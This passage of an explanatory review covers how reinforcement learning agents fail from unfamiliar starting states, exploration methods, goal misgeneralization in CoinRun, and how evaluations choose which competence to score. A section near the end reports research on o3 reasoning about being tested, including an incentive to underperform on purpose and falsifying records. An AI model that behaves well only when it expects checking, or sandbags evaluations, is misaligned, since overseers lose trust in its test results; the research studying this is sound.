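When the strangers continued from these states, they failed less than 4% of the time on average, so an agent could still succeed from nearly all of them. The states were also reachable, because a stranger had got to each one from the usual start.

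The table shows average failure rates when both agents had trained with the same type of algorithm but different random seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 are standard algorithms for controlling robots. "Robust PPO" covers two variants that train the agent to withstand small errors in its observations.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
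| Walker | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% | 39.5% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The humanoid PPO agents failed only 3.9% of the time in ordinary testing. The ant was the exception because its four legs make it hard to fall over. SAC did best overall, perhaps because its objective rewards varied actions, but its results differed greatly between agents, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points on the humanoid. The highest failure rate, 96.2%, occurred when TD3 agents took over the humanoid from robust PPO agents.

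Lan and colleagues watched the robots to find out why. Each agent had learned to keep its balance by holding its upper body in a different posture. An agent that took over had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. Plots of the visited states showed almost no overlap between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm. The robust agents had trained with slightly wrong observations, but starting in another agent's posture was a much larger change.

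SAC's value estimates partly predicted failure. When SAC agents took over the humanoid from TD3 agents, their estimates averaged 145 in states where they went on to fail and 261 where they succeeded, compared with about 590 in their own usual states. These lower estimates are compatible with the overestimates in Amidar, since an estimate can drop in an unfamiliar state and still be too high.

### Training for the relay

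Lan and colleagues first tried starting about nine in ten SAC training episodes in a state from a successful episode of a previously trained agent. With states from one such agent, the failure rate on the humanoid rose from 38% to 56%, possibly because the new agent overfitted to them. The rate was 24% with four agents and 11% with eight, and using sixteen brought no further improvement.

Training so many extra agents takes a lot of computation, so the paper's main method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, instead uses states the agent visited earlier in its own training. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the old ones gradually become unfamiliar. The program stores states after which the agent earned high rewards for 50 steps. To begin a restarted episode, it draws five stored states at random and uses the one with the lowest value estimate. The table shows the method's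 failure rates in the relay test.

| Robot and stranger | Ordinary SAC | SAC with starts from 16 other agents | SAC with starts from its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC stranger | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid, robust PPO stranger | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker, SAC stranger | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper, SAC stranger | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

The new method did not lower scores from the ordinary start. On the humanoid, the average return was 5,899 with the method and 5,650 without it, for the same number of training steps. An ordinary evaluation would therefore have shown almost none of the improvement.

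The choice of stored state mattered on the humanoid. With SAC strangers, picking a state at random gave a failure rate of 19.7%, compared with 5.8% when using the lowest of five estimates. The choice made little difference on the hopper, because the estimates for familiar and unfamiliar states were close together. Starts from other agents also worked better on the hopper. Lan and colleagues suggest that a one-legged robot can move in only a few ways, so 16 agents cover most of them.

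### Habits that depend on the usual path

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) offers a general explanation for such failures. Its main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later go to the goal of the same colour. The agent can remember the signal, and the best policy takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one.

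Once the agent has settled on these routes, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals the colour. A network can learn a simpler rule, to go from the upper path to the green goal, which is always correct while the agent follows its usual routes. Suau and colleagues then tested trained agents with a patch of ice that moved them from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal, although an agent that remembered the signal would still have chosen correctly.

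*Bad Habits* calls this policy confounding, because the policy itself creates the misleading correlation between location and colour. Early in training, the agent's random actions sometimes take it along the upper path after a purple signal. As the policy improves, these counterexamples disappear from its experience. More training on the usual routes therefore cannot correct the habit, which is consistent with the slight harm from longer training in Amidar. A running robot that always holds one posture may similarly use that posture as a shortcut for judging its situation. *Bad Habits* demonstrates the effect only in very small environments, and the remedies it suggests are partial.

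### A different starting corner

If narrow experience causes the failures, broader experience should reduce them. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) contains the simplest test of this. The agent trained in a 5 × 5 grid, always starting in one corner, with the goal four moves away in a neighbouring corner. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2, and every other move gave −0.04. During testing, only the starting corner changed, which put the agent eight moves from the goal.

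They compared two ways of exploring. Both agents used Q-learning with a separate table entry for each action in each square. One took a random action with a fixed probability. The other chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in square s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is about 2.6c for an action the agent has tried once and 0.26c for one it has tried 100 times.

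Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route, while the agent with random actions did worse, and its results varied much more over 100 runs. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its test score, so poor tuning does not explain the difference.

Both agents used tables, so the one with the bonus can only have succeeded by practising in more of the grid. This resembles Kakade and Langford's argument with the roles reversed. A broad distribution of experience helped because the evaluation start had moved away from the training start.

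Jiang and colleagues also developed a method for neural networks that explores states where more data would reduce uncertainty about value. It outperformed simpler exploration methods in Procgen and Crafter, two sets of computer-generated games that test agents on new levels. These levels differ in more than the agent's position, so the results are evidence that exploration helps in general, not that it specifically helps agents cope with a new start.

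### More varied replay in four rooms

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, separated reachable from unreachable test starts. They trained DQN agents in a small grid of four rooms, each three squares by three. The 40 training starts differed in the agent's position and direction, the location of the goal and the positions of the doorways. Each test set also had 40 starts:

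- The reachable set kept the doorways and goal from each training start and changed only the agent's position and direction.
- The unreachable set used doorway positions that never occurred in training.

Here a state is reachable if some policy could enter it from at least one training start. A state that puts the agent on a new square can be reachable, because the agent can walk there, but a state with a doorway where no training start has one is unreachable, because the agent cannot move doorways.

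All the agents began by acting at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions, over periods ranging from 50,000 steps to all 500,000 steps of training. A replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN learns from, kept every step, so longer exploration gave the agent more varied data throughout training.

Agents scored nearly the same from the training starts however long they had explored. But agents that explored for longer acted optimally in more of the reachable states and scored higher on both test sets. A lookup table would also produce the higher scores on the reachable set, but the higher scores on the unreachable set require the network to apply what it has learned to rooms it has never seen.

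As training continued after exploration ended, the buffer filled with repetitions of the agent's usual routes, and test scores began to fall, undoing some of the benefit. Sampling every stored state-action pair equally often prevented the decline and improved scores on both test sets, but slightly lowered training performance.

Weltevrede and colleagues froze the network's early layers and retrained the rest on data from only the usual routes, to find where in the network the improvement lay. The retrained agents matched the original agents' test performance, whether it was good or bad, so the varied data had changed the features that the network extracts from its input. Jiang and colleagues had emphasised benefits of exploration that do not depend on learned features. Their table proves that such benefits exist, but features accounted for most of the difference in the four rooms.

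### Explore-Go and accurate value targets

Extra experience can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a DQN agent was trained on 200 versions of a larger four-room grid and tested on 200 unreachable ones. Adding some random moves to its replay buffer slightly improved the test score but increased the average error in its value estimates over all the reachable states.

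The errors arise because Q-learning relies on its own estimates for the next state. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, its target is

r + γ × (the highest estimated value of any action in s′)

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best action in s′ is worth 0.8, but the network estimates 0.2. The target is then 0.18 instead of 0.72. An agent that follows its own policy from s′ soon learns the action's value. An exploring agent often takes a different action, so the estimate stays wrong and makes the estimates for earlier states wrong too.

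Weltevrede and colleagues propose Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with an exploration phase. In this phase, a separate policy looks for unfamiliar states and ignores the task's rewards. In the four rooms, the phase lasts a random number of steps, up to 50. The agent then attempts the task from the state it has reached, treating that state as the start of its episode, and learns only from this second part. This produces an exploratory start distribution using only the ordinary reset. During evaluation, the agent skips the exploration phase.

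An example with coloured backgrounds shows how training in reachable states can help an agent in unreachable ones. The agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must move to the centre. Each start has its own background colour, so on the best routes the colour always predicts the right move. An agent trained with PPO solved all four versions but often failed on a white background, which it could not reach in training. Explore-Go first moves the agent to the other ends of the cross, so each colour occurs with every correct move. The agent must then use its position to succeed, and it did much better on the white background.

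In the four rooms, Explore-Go improved test scores for both DQN and PPO, although PPO did somewhat worse in training. Three comparisons support the explanation about value targets:

- DQN agents that kept exploring throughout training tried more of the possible actions than Explore-Go, but had larger value errors and lower test scores.
- Giving DQN a larger exploration bonus had the same effects.
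- Adding the data from the exploration phase to Explore-Go's own replay buffer increased its value error and lowered its test score.

All comparisons counted the exploration steps, so Explore-Go did better while learning from less data. But these results do not separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of the methods' other differences. In the version published in 2026, Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully isolated or proved the trade-off between broad coverage and accurate values.

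The benefit also appeared in a three-dimensional maze based on the game Doom, where the agent saw only the view in front of it. It trained with four goal positions and was tested with 14. On two simulated robot tasks, Explore-Go gave at most a slight advantage when the agent received exact positions and velocities, but it clearly helped on one of them when the agent received camera images. Varied starts may matter more with images because images contain more irrelevant detail that can correlate with the right action by accident. Most of the tasks involved reaching a particular place or position, so it is unclear how well the method works for other goals.

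### When fine-tuning makes an agent worse elsewhere

Training can raise an agent's score from its usual start while making it perform worse from other states. Hamid, Orney and colleagues found this in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They tested agents in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the red ball", and in a related four-room task. The agents first learned to imitate expert demonstrations, then trained with reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction.

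For the test, Hamid and colleagues ran the imitation-trained policy 100 times on each combination, with extra randomness, and noted which rooms it entered. They then started each agent from ten random positions in each of those rooms. Every task could still be solved from these positions, but often by a quite different route.

The table shows success rates from the usual start, then from the new positions. REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient algorithm, and polychromic PPO is the method Hamid and colleagues propose.

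| Task | Before fine-tuning | PPO | REINFORCE | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34% → 30% | 46% → 21% | 73% → 41% | 80% → 61% |
| Pick up an object | 21% → 15% | 33% → 13% | 40% → 22% | 63% → 33% |
| Sequence of instructions | 20% → 20% | 32% → 17% | 45% → 19% | 47% → 31% |
| Hardest instructions | 21% → 24% | 39% → 27% | 33% → 23% | 45% → 34% |
| Four rooms | 70% → 65% | 89% → 15% | 90% → 83% | 92% → 89% |

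Fine-tuning with PPO raised the agent's score from the usual start on all five tasks but lowered its score from the new positions on four of them. The drop was largest in the four rooms task, where the PPO and REINFORCE agents had almost equal scores from the usual start but differed by 67 percentage points from the new positions.

Polychromic PPO rewards an agent for succeeding in varied ways. It groups attempts into sets of four and multiplies each set's average return by a measure of how many different combinations of rooms the attempts visited. Four successes through the same rooms score 0. If each success has a return of 1, three successes and a failure that use two different combinations score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Every attempt in a set receives the same credit, so the agent also learns from unsuccessful attempts in which it tries something new.

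This method performed best from the new positions, but its objective may not be the only reason. Unlike ordinary PPO, it also resets the environment to states in the middle of earlier episodes and runs eight new attempts from each, so its agents had a broader start distribution as well as a different reward.

Adding an exploration bonus to PPO lowered success from the new positions on four of the five tasks, so it did not reproduce the effect that Jiang and colleagues found with a similar bonus in their grid. One possible reason is that a table keeps its entries for squares the agent no longer visits, whereas later training can overwrite what a network has learned about them. The bonus also shrinks as the agent repeats its actions, so it may fade before the policy narrows. By contrast, the agent keeps practising from varied states until training ends in Explore-Go and in Lan and colleagues'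 method. It also does so in AuxSS, which did well from shifted starts in the lava maze.

### Results from larger systems

Much of the evidence that broader experience helps agents perform well from more states comes from small grids. The result for a new starting corner comes from a tabular agent on a 25-square grid, and the replay study used an 81-square grid. The measurements of value error also come from a grid, because they require the optimal value of every reachable state. Results from the relay test, Amidar and the Doom maze show that varied starts can help in larger environments, but none of them establishes which kind of variety works best.

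Tests on newer robot systems have found similar sensitivity to starts. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model succeeded in 96.8% of attempts on a standard set of tasks, but in only 60.8% when the robot began in a different position. When the lighting changed, it succeeded in 94.9%. The categories differ in difficulty, so the change in position may not account for the whole difference.

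*Retrieve to Act* (2026) measured how the success rate of the model GR00T N1.7 changed as the robot's joints started farther from their usual angles. The rate fell from 82% at a total offset of 0.1 radians to 11% at 0.5 radians. Adding a system that retrieves suitable short movements raised success by 56 percentage points across the tests with changed robot positions, so many of the failures were avoidable. Models like GR00T usually learn from demonstrations, so the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning.

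*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) ran a comparable test on language models. It took 200 questions that 15 models had each answered correctly eight times out of eight, and inserted distracting text into the models' reasoning. One small model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, then answered correctly only 60.6% of the time on average. It did worst, at 44%, when the distraction came at the beginning of its reasoning.

Success from other states does not guarantee success from the ordinary start either. *Where It Breaks* (2026) trained a vision-language agent to play Pac-Man, partly from saved positions in the middle of games. In one batch, all 132 restarted attempts began from eleven positions in two mazes. The agent could do well on these shorter problems and still complete fewer full games. From the ordinary start in eight new mazes, the trained agent cleared 78 of 96 games, while the agent it was based on had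 cleared none.

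## Which competence an evaluation should measure

An agent can do well from some starting states and badly from others, so a designer has to decide which of them its score should cover. The designer might measure the return from the start the agent will meet in use, its average success over many starts, its success from the worst start, its success in new environments, or the reward it earns while it learns. Each of these measures suits some tasks and misleads in others, so the choice depends on how people will use the agent.

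### The start that the agent will meet in use

If a robot arm moves identical parts from a tray to a conveyor belt and starts each move from the same position, the obvious quantity to measure is its return from that position. That measures the task as the designer defined it, and failure in a state that never occurs doesn't matter. Training the arm to succeed in other states could even make it worse at this task if its network is too small to do well in every state.

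A fixed start also makes results easy to repeat and prevents an agent from scoring well just by drawing easy starts. This advantage is smaller, because a fixed list of 100 starts is just as repeatable. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers can also compare two algorithms on matching random seeds, so that a difficult start affects both.

The case against a fixed start is that real use brings disturbances, handovers from people or other programs, and rare states that barely affect the score. Suppose the arm drops one part in 1,000 and never recovers from a drop. Its success rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and a test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of including no drops. An arm that handles a million parts will still fail about 1,000 times. Twenty episodes that begin just after a drop would reveal the problem.

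The strength of this objection depends on the test environment. If parts slip as often in the simulator as in the factory, the score from the fixed start weights those failures correctly, and enough episodes will measure it accurately. If the simulated arm never drops anything, more episodes will not reveal those failures. Leaving out a situation can hide a high failure rate. In the relay test, humanoid agents that failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary testing failed 81.6% of the time after a handover.

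Even when only the usual start matters, tests from other states can explain a disappointing score. Müller (2022), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, trained an agent on Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. Every episode began on the starting line, and the trained agent reached a goal in 80% of attempts from there. Müller then measured its success from every square of the map. The agent drove reliably only in the leftmost part, so its failures from the starting line probably occurred when its route took it outside that part.

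### Averages and worst cases

An evaluation of a driving program should average over many starts if the program may have to take over from a person anywhere on a route. Sharma and colleagues ran such a test on their simulated mug task, using starts spread uniformly over the possible states. Agents trained with frequent resets to the usual starts scored 37.4% lower on this test than from the usual starts. The drop was 14.3% for agents that had learned to return to the usual starts themselves, and 2% for agents that had followed a curriculum of starts.

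The average is misleading if its weights don't match how often each state occurs, or if a rare failure does serious harm. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) gives the example of a child running in front of a car. An agent can have a nearly optimal average and still handle this situation badly. The paper therefore uses maps of Racetrack that show an agent's result from each square, so that small areas of failure are visible.

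The choice of which quantity to average also matters. Müller compares two successful drives, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99. A car that drives fast and close to the walls finishes in 29 steps, for a return of 75.5. A slower car that keeps to the middle takes 37 steps, for a return of 69.6. Because crashing gives a reward of −20, the fast car could crash in about 6% of episodes and still have a higher average return than a slow car that never crashed. The owner of a real car would prefer the slow one, and should measure the probability of reaching the goal.

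Success in the worst state is a reasonable target when a single failure is unacceptable, but there may be no policy that does well there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) designed a Racetrack map with a narrow alley where even the best policy would often crash. They therefore use regret, the difference between the best achievable result from a state and the agent's own. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time from the alley, where 55% is possible, and 70% of the time from an open square, where 99% is possible, its regret is 5 percentage points in the alley and 29 in the open square, so it has more room to improve in the open square.

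The best achievable result is usually unknown. Gros and colleagues estimate it from the best result that earlier evaluations recorded in nearby states. Their estimate can make the regret look too small if the agent has never done well in those states.

Chance also makes the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time from each of 100 starts, and the designer runs 20 episodes from each. The lowest of the 100 measured rates will be about 70% on average. The designer can correct this by running new episodes from the start that scored lowest.

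A designer who measures only safety may end up preferring an agent that does nothing. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) tracked during training the safe rate, a measure of how far agents' choices satisfied a set of safety rules. The safe rate was high at first because the agents mostly stayed still or close to where they started. In a navigation task, it dropped late in training, when the success rate suggested that the agent had solved the task. A designer would need both rates to see that the agent had become more successful but less safe.

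### Reward earned while learning

Some agents keep learning for as long as people use them, so they never have a finished policy to score. Sharma and colleagues describe a home-cleaning robot, for example. The residents care how clean the home is the whole time, including while the robot is making mistakes.

Their framework, autonomous reinforcement learning, has separate scores for the learner and for the policy it produces. The continuing score is the average reward per step over the agent's lifetime:

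continuing score = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_h)/h, as the number of steps h grows

The deployed score concerns π_t, the learner's best guess at a good policy after t steps of training. It compares this policy with an optimal one from the evaluation starts and adds up the differences:

deployed shortfall = Σ_t [η_D(optimal) − η_D(π_t)]

The learner does not train on the test episodes. It may also explore with a different policy, and the rewards it misses while exploring do not count against it. The sum favours algorithms that learn quickly, so Sharma and colleagues also report the return of the final policy. The table adds the continuing scores for the mug and door tasks to the final returns from the comparison with MEDAL. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

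| How the agent gets its starts | Mug: reward per step while learning | Mug: final policy | Door: reward per step while learning | Door: final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from wherever it is | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.373 | 0.00 |
| Returns to the task's own starts | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.329 | 1.00 |
| Seeks unfamiliar states | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.369 | 0.54 |
| Follows a curriculum based on its performance | 0.009 | 0.98 | 0.574 | 0.94 |

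On the mug task, the agents that continued from wherever they were earned the most reward during learning but produced the worst final policies. On the door task, they earned about as much as the agents that returned to the usual starts. Yet their final policies never closed an open door, while the other agents' policies always did. The small differences in reward during learning may be due to chance, but the differences between the final policies are too large for that.

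Sharma and colleagues explain that an agent without a return policy has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting rewards. In the door task, this means leaving the door closed, because an agent that reopens it to practise gives up rewards in the meantime. The curriculum earned the most reward on this task and also produced a good final policy, so the two scores do not always conflict.

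The continuing score therefore suits the cleaning robot but would mislead someone who wanted a robot to close doors on request. Sharma and colleagues recommend scoring the deployed policy when a task takes many trials to learn and nobody can reset the environment after deployment. If resets remain easy, as they might at a waste-sorting plant, the agent can keep learning, and the continuing score is more appropriate.

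### New environments and the wrong aim

A company that sells robot vacuum cleaners needs them to work in homes its engineers have never seen, so it should test them in new environments. Testing in new environments would mislead the owner of the robot arm, because the agent that does best across many factories may not be the best in the owner's factory.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents perform in new environments. A program generates as many levels as the designer wants. In each level, the player starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent that succeeds in levels it has never seen appears to have learned to collect coins.

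In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable in the new situation but acts as though it had a different goal from the one the designer rewarded.

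More levels of the usual kind, with the coin at the right-hand end, could not have distinguished an agent that runs right from one that seeks the coin. Both can earn the same reward from every start, in which case their average scores are equal under any start distribution, and so are their worst-case scores. Starting the player halfway along the level would not separate them either, because the coin would still be to the right. A broad set of starts helps only if it varies the feature that distinguishes the two aims, here the position of the coin.

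The success rate can be ambiguous even when the coin is moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained with the coin in its usual place collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, 3.63 points above the 55.50% baseline for collecting coins in passing. The paper suggests that the agent may have gained those points by avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin.

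Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But Langosco and colleagues found that a maze task needed more variation. Their agents kept heading for the upper right corner of the maze unless the piece of cheese they were trained to reach had appeared in quite a large region around that corner during training.

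Several wrong aims can fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been running to the wall at the end of the level, or simply running right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The value estimates from the same training run were highest just before the wall, so they would have wrongly suggested that the agent was aiming for it.

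The feature that matters can also be a quantity. In another task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

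Moving the agent and moving the goal therefore test different things. The one-path policy in the 5 × 5 grid fails when it starts on an unfamiliar square, because it has learned a single route. A policy that can reach the top right corner from every square would pass that test but still fail if the goal moved to another corner.

### Evaluations that influence training

An evaluation is less independent when designers use its results to shape the agent. Choosing an algorithm's settings, such as its step size, by their scores overstates performance, just as choosing the best of several saved policies does. The overstatement grows with the number of settings the designer tries, even though the algorithm is no better.

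New runs of the chosen setting give an unbiased estimate of its performance, but Patterson and colleagues note that the chosen setting may not be the best one. An accurate score for it could therefore understate what the algorithm can do. They recommend repeating the whole selection many times on random resamples of the original runs, which shows how much the result depends on chance.

Scores can also determine where the agent trains. The method in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* interrupts training at regular intervals to apply statistical model checking, which runs the current policy from a state until its average result is known to a chosen accuracy. In Racetrack, it does this for every free square. One version then chooses the next training starts so that

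probability of starting in region J ∝ (1 − E(J) + ε) × β(J)

Here E(J) is the agent's result in the region, from 0 to 1, β(J) is the region's original probability, and ε is a small number that keeps every region in use. With ε = 0.1 and equal original probabilities, a square with a 20% success rate gets 4.5 times as many starts as one with a 90% rate. On Racetrack, versions of the method reduced the variance in return between squares by up to about 40% and slightly raised the average return.

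The designer can validly use the same squares for training and testing here because the task can begin on any of them and the final test covers them all. If the designer tested only a sample of squares and then trained more on the weak ones, the improved scores would not be reliable evidence about the rest of the map, and the designer would need to test new squares.

Choosing which runs to report can also distort a comparison. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs for each method, so its scores show what the methods can achieve rather than what a typical run would produce. Gros and colleagues, who extended the approach to restart from states visited in training, report averages from the task's original starts but leave out agents that never reached the goal.

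Separate teams can help keep an evaluation independent. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The training plan puts the objects in random places in every episode. A verification team builds a simplified probability model and uses PRISM, a model-checking program, to test whether the vehicle meets its safety requirements. The example assumes that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so an error in the simulator could mislead every team.

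### Models that reason about the test

A language model may behave differently because it recognises signs of a test, even if designers never use that test to guide training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied this in o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on the company's alignment research blog. They define metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story. For example, a model asked to fix a program might consider whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut. A model can do this without believing it is in a test, since it might also reason about monitoring in ordinary use.

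Metagaming increased during training to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had included no alignment tests. Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1% at the end of capability training to 58.3% in the released model.

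A model that behaves well in a test because it expects someone to check may behave badly in use if it believes that nobody will. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a setting with sensitive data, where a model might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged.

Their results do not show that metagaming always improves test behaviour, because high rates of metagaming also occurred alongside high rates of misbehaviour. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capability training and release. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

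One of their comparisons works much like moving the coin, because it changes only one detail of the prompt. They told the model that it was in an evaluation and that its deployment would be blocked if it scored above a certain threshold or, in a second version, below it. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. The reasoning therefore depended on the incentive and not just on the mention of an evaluation.

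Metagaming was rare in actual use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote out.

### A table of training starts and evaluation starts

An evaluation can serve everyone who might use an agent by reporting a table of scores instead of a single one. For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot carries boxes to a loading bay on the east wall. It normally starts at its charging dock, but 5% of jobs begin when a person who has been steering it hands over control. The designer trains it in three ways and tests each version from several kinds of start. A planning program with a complete map provides a reference for what is possible.

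| Training starts | Dock | Average of 20 handover points | Narrow aisle (worst handover point) | Bay on another wall | New warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock only | 98% | 60% | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| Half dock, half random positions | 96% | 92% | 70% | 15% | 34% |
| Half dock, half random positions, with the bay on a random wall in 10% of episodes | 95% | 91% | 68% | 88% | 52% |
| Planning program, for reference | 99% | 97% | 72% | 98% | 97% |

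Each success rate for the trained robots is averaged over the final policies of ten training runs, with exploration switched off. The designer chose the algorithm's settings using other handover points and other warehouses. The narrow aisle was the worst point in an initial set of episodes, and the table reports results from new episodes there.

The best choice for this warehouse depends on how common handovers are. If they make up a share h of jobs, the overall success rates of the first two versions are

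dock only: 98 − 38h

half dock, half random positions: 96 − 4h

When handovers make up 5% of jobs (h = 0.05), the robot trained only from the dock succeeds slightly more often, at 96.1% compared with 95.8% for the robot with broader training. The broadly trained robot does better once handovers exceed about 6% of jobs. It is also the better choice at 5% if failures after a handover are much more serious than failures from the dock. If each one counts as ten dock failures, the dock-only robot's weighted total is 21.9 per 100 jobs, compared with 7.8 for the other robot.

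The designer should also check which differences are larger than the variation between training runs. If the success rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.3. Chance could then easily explain the two-point gap from the dock, but not the 32-point gap from the handover points.

Random starting positions raise success only from 12% to 15% when the bay is on another wall. The robot has probably learned to drive to the east wall, and it needs episodes with the bay elsewhere to learn to look for the bay. More practice in the narrow aisle would probably achieve little, because the robot's 70% success rate there is already close to the planning program's 72%.
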